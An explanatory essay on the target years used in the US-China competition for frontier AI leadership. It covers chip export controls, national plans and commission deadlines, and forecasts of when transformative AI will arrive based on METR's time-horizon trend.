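# Target dates and time horizons in the competition for frontier AI leadership

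## What a target year is and how a forecast becomes one

In debates about artificial intelligence policy, a target year is a year by which a government or an analyst says a country must win or keep a lead in AI. Most target years concern the competition between the United States and China. The leaders of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body mandated by the US Congress, wrote in their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* (2021) that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, named 2026 or 2027 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) as the most likely date for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. Anthropic chose 2028 for its policy paper on the American lead, *2028* (2026). China's State Council set 2030 as the year for the country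 to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation, in a plan translated into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

These years differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is advancing, and partly because the years refer to different things. One may be an army's deadline for adopting software, and another a forecast of when superhuman machines will arrive.

### Compute and export controls

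Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models keep getting better, so a country has to keep improving its own to stay at the frontier. Companies train a model by running an enormous number of calculations that fit it to text, code and other data. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes calculations. Compute is the processing power used for both. It comes from specialised chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones.

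Chips matter so much to the argument about dates because more training compute improves a model's results fairly smoothly across many tasks, a pattern AI researchers call scaling laws. In Amodei's invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, and he guessed in early 2025 that the amount needed was falling by a factor of about four a year. He says this doesn't reduce demand for chips, because companies use the compute they save to train smarter models.

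Export controls are the main tool with which the United States limits China's compute. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded them in stages since October 2022. They restrict both the AI chips China can buy now and the equipment it needs to make its own later. The most important restricted equipment is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML builds. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines and makes advanced chips with older ones. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025), from the International Center for Law & Economics, cites an estimate that this kept SMIC's output of advanced chips in the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands.

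The rules sometimes loosen as well as tighten. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule against a common way around the controls, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China.

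### Four kinds of date

An arrival forecast gives the year in which someone expects a capability to exist. Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 is an example. A year later, he wrote that powerful AI could come within as little as one to two years (Fortune, 2026). In *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that many leaders at the top AI companies expect superintelligence in three to five years, provided that scaling laws continue to hold, though other researchers are more sceptical. He defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. That is a higher bar than Amodei's, which explains some of the difference between the two forecasts.

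A planning milestone is a goal that an institution sets for itself or for its government. Examples include the NSCAI's 2025 target and the three steps in DigiChina's text of the Chinese plan: parity with advanced levels by 2020, some world-leading technologies by 2025, and general leadership by 2030. The plan also calls for a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan in 2025 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. Whether officials meet or miss a milestone does not show when superhuman AI will arrive.

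Another kind of target year is the year in which an existing advantage runs out. Marine Corps Times (2021) quoted the NSCAI's warning that the United States, if it did not act, would probably lose its leadership in AI to China "in the next decade", which means by about 2031. The commission therefore gave two dates, six years apart, that do not contradict each other. Warnings of this kind are hard to judge afterwards, because if the United States still leads in 2031, the commission may have been wrong or the government may have acted on its warning.

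The fourth kind is the decision deadline, the last year in which a choice can still take effect before the event it is meant to influence. Deadlines rarely appear in titles. Anthropic's paper has 2028 in its title because the company expects transformative AI, which it describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by then. The deadline appears in the conclusion, where Anthropic writes that the decisions policymakers make "this year", meaning 2026, will determine the outcome. The paper also contains a date of the third kind. In its favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030.

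The 2030 date in the Chinese plan is a milestone, and nothing in the plan supports treating it as Washington's deadline to respond. How long Washington has depends on how long its own measures take to work.

### What a country can lead in

A lead can be in model capability, in compute or in adoption, and each runs on its own clock.

The capability lead is the shortest. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. A lead of that size can shrink or double within a generation of models, so anyone who cares mainly about capability will name a near date. The compute lead is larger and slower to change. Segal puts the American share of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at 15%. China can narrow this lead by buying, renting or smuggling chips, but closing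 it with domestic chips requires factories and machines that take many years to develop. Adoption means the actual use of AI by companies, agencies and armed forces. The NSCAI's 2025 target was for adoption, so the Defense Department could have met it even if the best model in the world that year had been Chinese.

Participants in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about whether compute or adoption matters more. The opening post, *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* (2025), considers a scenario in which AI arrives gradually and adds one to five percentage points to annual growth by 2030. It argues that the gains would then go to whoever uses the models most, wherever the chips are. If Chinese firms were allowed to automate their factories with AI agents and American firms were not, China would get the growth. A commenter who works on chip export policy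 replied that compute and adoption cannot be separated, because with ten times the compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents as China even if the models were equally good.

The reply is persuasive for AI that does long stretches of work on its own, since each additional AI worker needs chips. It has less force where law or habit keeps people from using AI they could afford. Compute limits how much AI a country can use, but a country can use far less than that limit allows. Anthropic ranks capability first but concedes that China could gain more by adopting AI faster than it lost by using slightly weaker models.

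### From arrival to deadline

The reasoning that turns a forecast into a target year has a simple form. Take the year in which the decisive capability should arrive, subtract the time a policy needs before it affects AI models, and the result is the deadline for deciding:

deadline = expected arrival − policy delay

Amodei's essay shows how the first term becomes politically important. He argues that AI smarter than almost all humans will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. In his view, American companies will have the chips, but China will have them only if export controls fail. The controls therefore determine whether both countries have such AI or only the United States and its allies do. In the second case, a temporary lead could become lasting, because AI can help build better AI.

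The essay does not estimate the delay, but Erich Grunewald, an analyst who has studied Chinese chipmaking, gave his own estimates in a forum comment under *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*. He estimated that a buyer needs 6 to 12 months to procure and install chips, and a developer then needs 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. The total is 12 to 30 months, which he rounds to one or two years. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to affect AI models because they must first affect chip production. He expected equipment controls imposed in 2025 to affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models around 2030, a delay of about five years.

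The one precedent he cites fits that figure reasonably well. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and in his view the effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023. If the effect takes four years to reach the chips and another one or two to reach the models, the total delay is five or six years.

New factories are slower still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's leading-edge chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020, and about five years passed before the plant produced chips. With a year or two added for installation and training, the delay is six or seven years. (Grunewald put construction at four years in Arizona and two to three in Taiwan, which would shorten it.) The subtraction then gives these deadlines:

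| Measure | Delay before it affects models | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on AI chips | 1–2 years | 2026–2027 | 2028–2029 | 2033–2034 |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | about 5 years | 2023 | 2025 | 2030 |
| A new chip factory in the US | 6–7 years | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2028–2029 |

For anyone who expects the decisive capability in 2028, chip controls are the only one of the three measures that a government can still adopt in time, and it has to do so in 2026 or 2027. This is the window Anthropic refers to as "this year". New equipment controls would come too late for 2028, though they may help in later years. The forum post accepts Grunewald's delays but uses them to argue against him, since a measure that starts to work in 2030 is irrelevant if superhuman AI arrives in 2029 or 2030.

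Looser controls affect models after the same delay. H200 chips that reach China under the January 2026 rule would show up in Chinese models from 2027 or 2028. The November rule on rented chips should affect models sooner, because those chips are already running. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they risk restrictions on future exports. If some lose their Chinese customers in February 2027, the effect on models would appear between August 2027 and August 2028, based on Grunewald's figure of 6 to 18 months for training.

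The table gives the latest year for a first effect. A large effect takes longer because China keeps the chips it already has. A government that meets the deadline also gains less than the subtraction suggests if its rule lets smuggled chips through. Amodei thought in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites a federal prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers.

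### The same sum for 2035

If the decisive capability arrives in 2035, the deadline for chip controls moves to 2033 or 2034, and the drawbacks of acting early begin to matter. Nvidia loses its Chinese sales for years, while Chinese chipmakers gain a protected home market and a strong reason to improve. ICLE describes how a longer timeline reverses the preferred policy. If transformative AI is two or three years away, denying China chips limits what it can run at the critical time, but if it is ten or more years away, China will probably build its own chip industry first, and the controls may have sped that up. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom ICLE cites, would drop the controls on chips and strengthen those on equipment. That combination is consistent with the table, because equipment controls still have time to work if the capability arrives in 2035.

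Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applied this logic to the H200 decision in February 2026. It based its argument on the claim that AI progress had plateaued, which events that spring contradicted. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Someone with other reasons to expect superintelligence to arrive late can still use the conditional argument.

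But it does need a second date, the year in which China can make competitive AI chips in quantity. Chip controls affect the outcome only if the decisive capability arrives before that year. The commenter who defended controls in the forum thread thought China could largely catch up in chip manufacturing after 2035 but probably not sooner. Grunewald expected China to lack EUV machines until at least 2030 and plausibly well into the following decade, and thought controls could affect China's compute even in the 2040s. He pointed out that SMEE, a Chinese company founded 23 years earlier to build lithography machines, still had almost no market share. If he is right, a 2035 arrival weakens the case for chip controls much less than ICLE's second scenario implies.

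The forecast arrival date keeps changing. The forecast Amodei made in January 2025 implied a deadline for chip controls somewhere between 2024 and 2026. The one he made in January 2026, taking the earliest date it allowed, implied 2025 to 2027. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, also quoted by ICLE, said that the heads of AI companies had been saying "two years" for a while and had their own incentives. He added a few years and arrived at 2030 or a little later. By his estimate, chip controls could wait until 2028 or 2029, but decisions on equipment were due in 2025.

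## Dates in national plans and commissions

Forecasts of powerful AI shift from year to year, but official target years rarely do. The State Council, China's cabinet, set 2030 as its target year in July 2017 and kept it after the release of ChatGPT and the American chip controls. In 2022, an American policy group that grew out of the NSCAI chose 2025–2030, and it kept those years even as its reasons for them changed. Governments and commissions took most of their dates from five-year plans, budget cycles and terms of office, so the dates are weak evidence of when AI will become decisive, though they are good evidence of what officials decided to fund and count.

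### China's 2017 plan

In the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, as translated by DigiChina, the State Council admits that China lacks major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, lacks high-end chips and has far too few leading researchers. The plan's steps for 2020, 2025 and 2030 cover the economy as well as technology.

By 2020, China's AI technology and applications should be "in step with globally advanced levels", and the AI industry should be "a new important economic growth point". By 2025, "some technologies and applications" should lead the world, and AI should become "the main driving force for China's industrial upgrading and economic transformation". By 2030, Chinese theories, technologies and applications should all reach world-leading levels, which would make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center".

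Each step also has two targets for industry size, one for the core AI industry and one for the related industries whose growth AI drives. The growth rates below are calculated from these targets.

| By | Core AI industry | Growth needed since the previous step | Related industries | Growth needed since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | – | over 1 trillion yuan | – |
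| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | 22% a year | over 5 trillion yuan | 38% a year |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | 20% a year | over 10 trillion yuan | 15% a year |

These are the figures of an industrial plan, with the core industry growing by about a fifth each year throughout and growth in the related industries slowing after 2025. Planners who expected machines to match human intelligence before 2030 would have had reason to project accelerating growth. In its research goals for 2030, the State Council lists "brain-inspired intelligence" and "autonomous intelligence" as fields for breakthroughs, but does not specify what level of ability machines should reach.

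The years 2020, 2025 and 2030 come from China's planning calendar, as the final years of three successive five-year plans. Elsa Kania, one of the AI plan's translators, wrote in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) that Chinese science planners launched 15 "megaprojects" for 2030 in August 2016, including one on big data and one on intelligent manufacturing and robotics, but none on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology added "AI 2.0" as the sixteenth in May 2017, two months before the State Council issued the AI plan. The planners had therefore chosen 2030 for science policy as a whole before they gave AI its own project.

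In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers called China's AI plan "not a moonshot". Landing a person on the Moon and bringing them back is a goal with one clear test, whereas the plan is a long list of wishes with little about how to fulfil them except by spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the influence of the science ministry, which was losing power and now tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. DigiChina's editors later wrote in *AI Policy and China* that the plan's drafters might themselves admit that their dozen-year targets were "educated guesses".

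Such guesses still affect spending. Creemers warned against treating the plan as a formality, because officials use political capital to draft such a document and then commit real resources to carrying it out. He also thought foreign readers exaggerated its international aims. Much of it addresses domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country and traffic in the largest cities. Kania took the international aims more seriously and thought China might surpass the United States.

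Triolo and Webster raised a problem that still makes it hard to judge China's goal of leading in AI by 2030. Many applications depend on local data, so a Chinese company could build the world's best language software for Chinese users and have nothing to sell in other languages. They also expected Chinese firms to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030 regardless of the plan, because private companies already had momentum. A Chinese lead in that year would therefore not prove that the plan had caused it.

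### From industry size to adoption

In August 2025 the State Council issued a second major AI policy, known as AI Plus. *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, treats it as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap. AI Plus keeps the 2030 date, but its main numerical targets are for AI use rather than for sales and rank, as in 2017.

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), published in translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets a target of over 70% for the spread of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. It also calls for AI to be part of science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation by then. By 2035, China should have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and smart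 society.

The percentages are imprecise because the State Council does not say what they are percentages of, which could be people, firms or devices in use. Elsewhere, the document's examples of smart terminals include AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, smart home equipment and wearables. Consumers replacing old phones could therefore take China a long way towards 90%, even if factories and hospitals did not change how they work. Adoption of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, would be a harder test, but the document sets no separate target for them.

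The year 2035 comes from the Communist Party's general programme, which sets it as the date for "basically realizing socialist modernization". The year 2027 has several meanings in the AI debate. In AI Plus it is a first checkpoint, two years after the policy's release, and a later plan for the energy sector, also in CSET's translation, uses it the same way. It is also the hundredth anniversary of the People's Liberation Army, which has its own modernisation goals for that date. Neither use is related to the American forecasts of superhuman AI in 2027.

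The National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, on 12 March 2026, according to China Briefing's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Triolo, in the same collection, called AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. The plan supports AI agents, robots, national data collections and a network that pools computing power across the country, and it raises the possibility of very large computing clusters.

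EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, lists 20 indicators for the economy and society in its main table, none of them specific to AI. The closest is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. Research spending should grow by more than 7% a year. The planners labelled both targets "anticipatory", which is weaker than the "binding" label they gave to those for grain, energy capacity and years of schooling.

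The plan's goal for China's global rank is also cautious. It says China should secure "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" of science and technology, which falls far short of being the world's primary centre of any one of them. According to Triolo, the plan also has no headline target for chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, and that planners are therefore trying to waste less of the computing power China already has.

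News coverage of the plan was less cautious. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) presented technological dominance as a core goal of Chinese national security. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted a promise of "extraordinary measures" and quoted researchers who saw a new confidence. Both accounts fit the plan's language, but a general ambition to dominate technology does not imply a target year for any particular system.

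### Does Beijing have a date for general AI?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. None of China's three main documents sets a target year for it. The 2017 plan does not include general AI as a goal in any of its three steps. AI Plus sets targets for devices and agents but leaves out general AI. The five-year plan encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for that year alone, does not mention the subject.

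Johanna Costigan, a co-editor of the DigiChina forum, reads this as deliberate restraint. She notes that the Chinese term in the plan translates as "general-purpose", which describes how widely a system can be used, while American definitions usually compare a machine's intelligence with a human's. She thinks the word "pathways" suggests a goal some years away, worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for the annual one. Companies may pursue AGI, and Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, has publicly said he wants to build it. But officials have made clear that Chinese AI as a whole should not become a pursuit of AGI.

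Others assume that Beijing is in the race. SCSP, the American group that works with the 2025–2030 window, writes in *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) that other nations see what AGI could do for their security and wealth and "will undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve it". It offers no Chinese document as support for this claim. Chorzempa's comparison of the American and Chinese plans provides some indirect evidence. Both governments describe AI as crucial to a strategic contest and want to accelerate it, and the Chinese text uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions. But he also repeats the common description of Chinese labs as "fast followers" that concentrate on spreading open models while American labs race for AGI.

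The published record supports Costigan's view of what the government has promised. It does not rule out a secret programme, and very large computing clusters would be useful for general AI whatever officials call them. But any claim that China has set a deadline for AGI, in 2030 or any other year, needs evidence from outside these plans.

Even if Costigan is right, Washington may have little extra time. If Chinese companies can copy an American advance within months, general AI will reach China soon after it reaches the United States, even if no official in Beijing ever planned for it or set a date. How fast they can follow depends on how far their models trail American ones and on their supply of chips.

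### American commissions and the AI Action Plan

The NSCAI *Final Report* set a two-part goal for being "AI-ready" by 2025: the Defense Department should have the foundations for using AI everywhere, and the armed forces should have reached a state of readiness. In *Chapter 3*, readiness means that service members have "baseline digital literacy" and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI in training, exercises and operations. The commission also set a deadline of the end of 2021 for a set of readiness performance goals and for the design of a network that all the services could share.

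NSCAI's *Chapter 2* covers the foundations, which include a common digital infrastructure, a workforce that can use it and modern business practices. It recommends that new weapons programmes follow the design of this infrastructure and that existing ones connect to it by 2025 where possible. The commission also wanted the department to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development, up from about $1.5 billion.

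The commission does not base its 2025 target on a forecast of what AI would be able to do. Its staff did project how far the Defense Department would adopt AI by 2030 under the two budgets, and concluded that faster adoption required the larger one. They used past spending and the department's budget requests for 2021 to 2025, and the commission may have chosen 2025 because it was the last year for which they had figures. The staff warned that their estimates had "significant, difficult to estimate margins of error". A target for civilian research also seems to be based on budget arithmetic. Funding was to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021.

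The commission separately warned of losing the lead to China within a decade "if current trends do not change". It also warned that the military could lose its technological advantage within the same period unless the armed forces adopted AI faster.

The commission wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced microelectronics, but set no date for this goal. A generation is one step to a finer manufacturing process, which has usually taken leading chipmakers two or three years, so this meant a lead of roughly four to six years. The commission conceded in the same report that the United States depended almost entirely on foreign factories for the most advanced chips. The country could keep such a lead only with Taiwan's production and by limiting China's access to equipment, so the commission also asked for export controls coordinated with allies.

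SCSP, which former NSCAI leaders and staff founded in October 2021 with private money, changed 2025 from a deadline to the start of a window. Its *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) gives several reasons for a window from 2025 to 2030. China's leaders had to carry out their main military and economic plans in the 2020s, before an ageing population and slower growth made that harder, and they might take greater risks because they knew it. The Chinese military was building the ability to invade Taiwan. Companies and countries would soon decide whose technology platforms the world would use, and Europe and China were already writing the rules. A new US presidential term would also begin in 2025, and the next set of proposals had to be ready for it.

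Of these, the electoral calendar explains the starting year best and has the least to do with China. The demographic argument supports a dangerous period before 2030, but it also implies that America's position improves afterwards. The outcome in 2030 would last only if the winners of the platform contest kept what they had won. SCSP's own example of such a contest is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, where Chinese companies were on their way to supplying much of the world. By SCSP's account, American diplomacy and export controls slowed them after they had pulled ahead. Because that late response had an effect, a hard closing date is less plausible.

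SCSP kept its 2025–2030 window when its argument for it changed. The 2022 report covers technologies including biotechnology, quantum computing and new forms of energy. By 2024, after ChatGPT's release, SCSP was telling the government to prepare for AGI and still described success "between 2025 and 2030" as critical. In January 2025, SCSP's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) updated its assessment of twelve technology areas that it had picked three years earlier as central to the 2025–2030 competition. SCSP's *What We Do* describes the period up to 2030 as "the critical window for shaping the future".

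SCSP openly modelled its 2024 document on NSC-68, the secret American strategy paper of 1950 on the Soviet threat, and quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson's remark that NSC-68 was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". The 2024 document's window, with its two round numbers, suits the same aim of persuading senior officials.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, sets no year by which the United States must win or secure the lead. Its aim, as Chorzempa quotes it in the DigiChina forum, is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and most of its measures remove what the administration sees as obstacles to building and using AI. A government can lose dominance in any year, so the goal has no end date. The best-known American deadlines come from advisory bodies, think tanks and companies, which can only recommend dates to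 the government.

### Three other governments

Elsewhere, dated goals are mostly about use and infrastructure. The European Union's Digital Decade programme of 2022 calls for at least 75% of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. Companies that use any one of the three count, so Europe could reach the target with many companies that use no AI. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommends increasing the capacity of the country's public AI research computers at least twentyfold by 2030, which is the easiest of these goals to check because the machines can be counted.

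The United Arab Emirates comes closest to China in stating its goal as a rank among countries. Its national strategy aims to make the country one of the world's leaders in AI by 2031, the federation's sixtieth anniversary. None of the three goals depends on general AI arriving by its target date.

### What became of 2020 and 2025

China's goal for 2020, to be in step with the most advanced countries, has no agreed test, and whether China met it depends on the year and the technology considered. In 2022 SCSP judged that the United States had a small lead in AI and that China was catching up quickly, which is close to what the State Council had asked for. Chinese officials seem to have been less satisfied. Researcher Meicen Sun, quoted by MIT FutureTech in March 2026, recalled that five years earlier the country's science policymakers still saw themselves as catching up. ChatGPT appeared two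 months after SCSP's report, and by 2024 SCSP was praising American leadership in generative AI.

China met its 2025 goal that "some" technologies should lead the world, but the goal was almost impossible to miss. The State Council had already written in the same 2017 plan that China led the world in voice and visual recognition. Driverless taxis are a newer example. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, notes in the DigiChina forum that they had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by March 2026, when six American cities allowed them commercially.

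The economic goal fared worse. The 2017 plan called for AI to be the main force behind China's industrial upgrading by 2025. In August 2025, the State Council wrote in AI Plus that the intelligent economy would be "a major growth pole" by 2030. This goal is weaker and closely resembles the 2017 plan's 2020 goal for the AI industry. The State Council did not say it had missed a target, but setting a similar goal for a later date suggests that the economy had changed more slowly than the planners of 2017 had hoped.

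The sales targets look like the clearest success. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed think tank, put the country's AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024. If it counted roughly what the planners had meant by the core industry, China had more than doubled its 2025 target and was close to the 2030 one. But the 2017 targets don't list which businesses belong to the core, and counting more of them gives a larger number. China Briefing's comparison shows the core industries of the broader digital economy also passing their 2025 target, at 10.5% of GDP against a goal of 10%.

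Beating a target easily may also mean that the target was low. In the forum, Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that China's clean-energy plans habitually promise too little and deliver more, and points out that the country installed about 950 gigawatts of solar power in five years. If AI planners have the same habit, their 2030 targets are closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

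In 2015, China's Made in China 2025 plan set targets for ten sectors. The report *Made in China 2025*, by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that the country met or exceeded many of them and usually made large gains even where it fell short. The commission has no motive to flatter Beijing, and its finding is a reason to take a Chinese 2030 target seriously as a sign of where money and effort will go, at least when the target is numerical.

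The 2017 plan had less success in closing the gaps it had identified at the start. It called for notable advances in core devices and high-end equipment by 2020, but in 2026, according to Triolo, planners were still calling for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies". It also called for a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical rules by 2025. China does have rules for particular uses of AI, but in the second half of 2025 AI Plus still called on officials to refine the rules and advance the legislation. Because the 2017 plan called only for an initial framework, this target counts as partly met.

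The US Defense Department probably missed the NSCAI's 2025 date. In March 2025, *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) still recommended that the department invest in data and other basic requirements for AI, make its software work together and build up its software talent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts* summarised the commission's advice as a need for a "software literate" workforce and a central store for data from all the services. Those are two of the foundations that the NSCAI had wanted in place by 2025. However, commissions exist to find shortcomings, and this one did not measure readiness. The NSCAI had also set no numerical threshold for "baseline" literacy, leaving that to the performance goals it wanted from the department in 2021.

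The date in the NSCAI's warning about China is still several years away, but the date in one of the older warnings behind it has passed. The NSCAI cited General Joseph Dunford to show that the military would lose its superiority if trends continued. In June 2017 Dunford, then the highest-ranking American officer, told the Senate that the United States would lose its ability to project power within five years, but it still had that ability in June 2022.

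## Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive

Most official target years come from planning calendars, but a deadline tied to the arrival of decisive AI needs a forecast. Forecasts now range from 2027 to the next century. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some ask experts or practised forecasters, and some compare existing forecasts. Transformative AI means AI that can change the economy or the balance of power on a large scale, but most forecasts are for something narrower, such as AI that can do a month of programming or replace a company's researchers. Years could pass between that event and a transformed economy.

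### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models by measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates.

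An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The same curve gives a shorter horizon for 80% success.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire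 or a freelancer, because an experienced employee who already knew the project would be faster.

The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. By May the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR added harder tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

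### From 27 hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours. The time until models reach it is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

months = doubling time × log₂(167 / 27) = doubling time × 2.63

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait is 9.5 months, until September 2027. With the older doubling time of seven months, it is 18.4 months, until June 2028.

Reliability matters about as much as speed. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that the 80% horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026. In October he judged that forecast on track (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table uses his figure for 80% success and METR's 27 hours for 50%, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

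| Length of task and success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One month, 80% | June 2028 | October 2029 |
| One year, 50% | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| One year, 80% | July 2029 | November 2031 |

So a single trend gives dates four years apart, depending on how much work a model must do, how reliably, and whether the recent pace lasts. The trend's starting horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the human testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. That alone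 could make the September 2027 date about four months too early or too late.

### What could break the trend

The pace could slow because much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for right answers. A company can multiply its spending on this very quickly while the amounts are small, but once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the computing budget, that spending can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January figures, argued on these grounds that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

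Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's figures, the horizon was under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so models passed through this easier range in the years when growth seemed to take off. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 4.4 months, although METR used different tasks for the two measurements.

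The larger doubt is whether the trend applies outside programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In METR's November tests, models did worse on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

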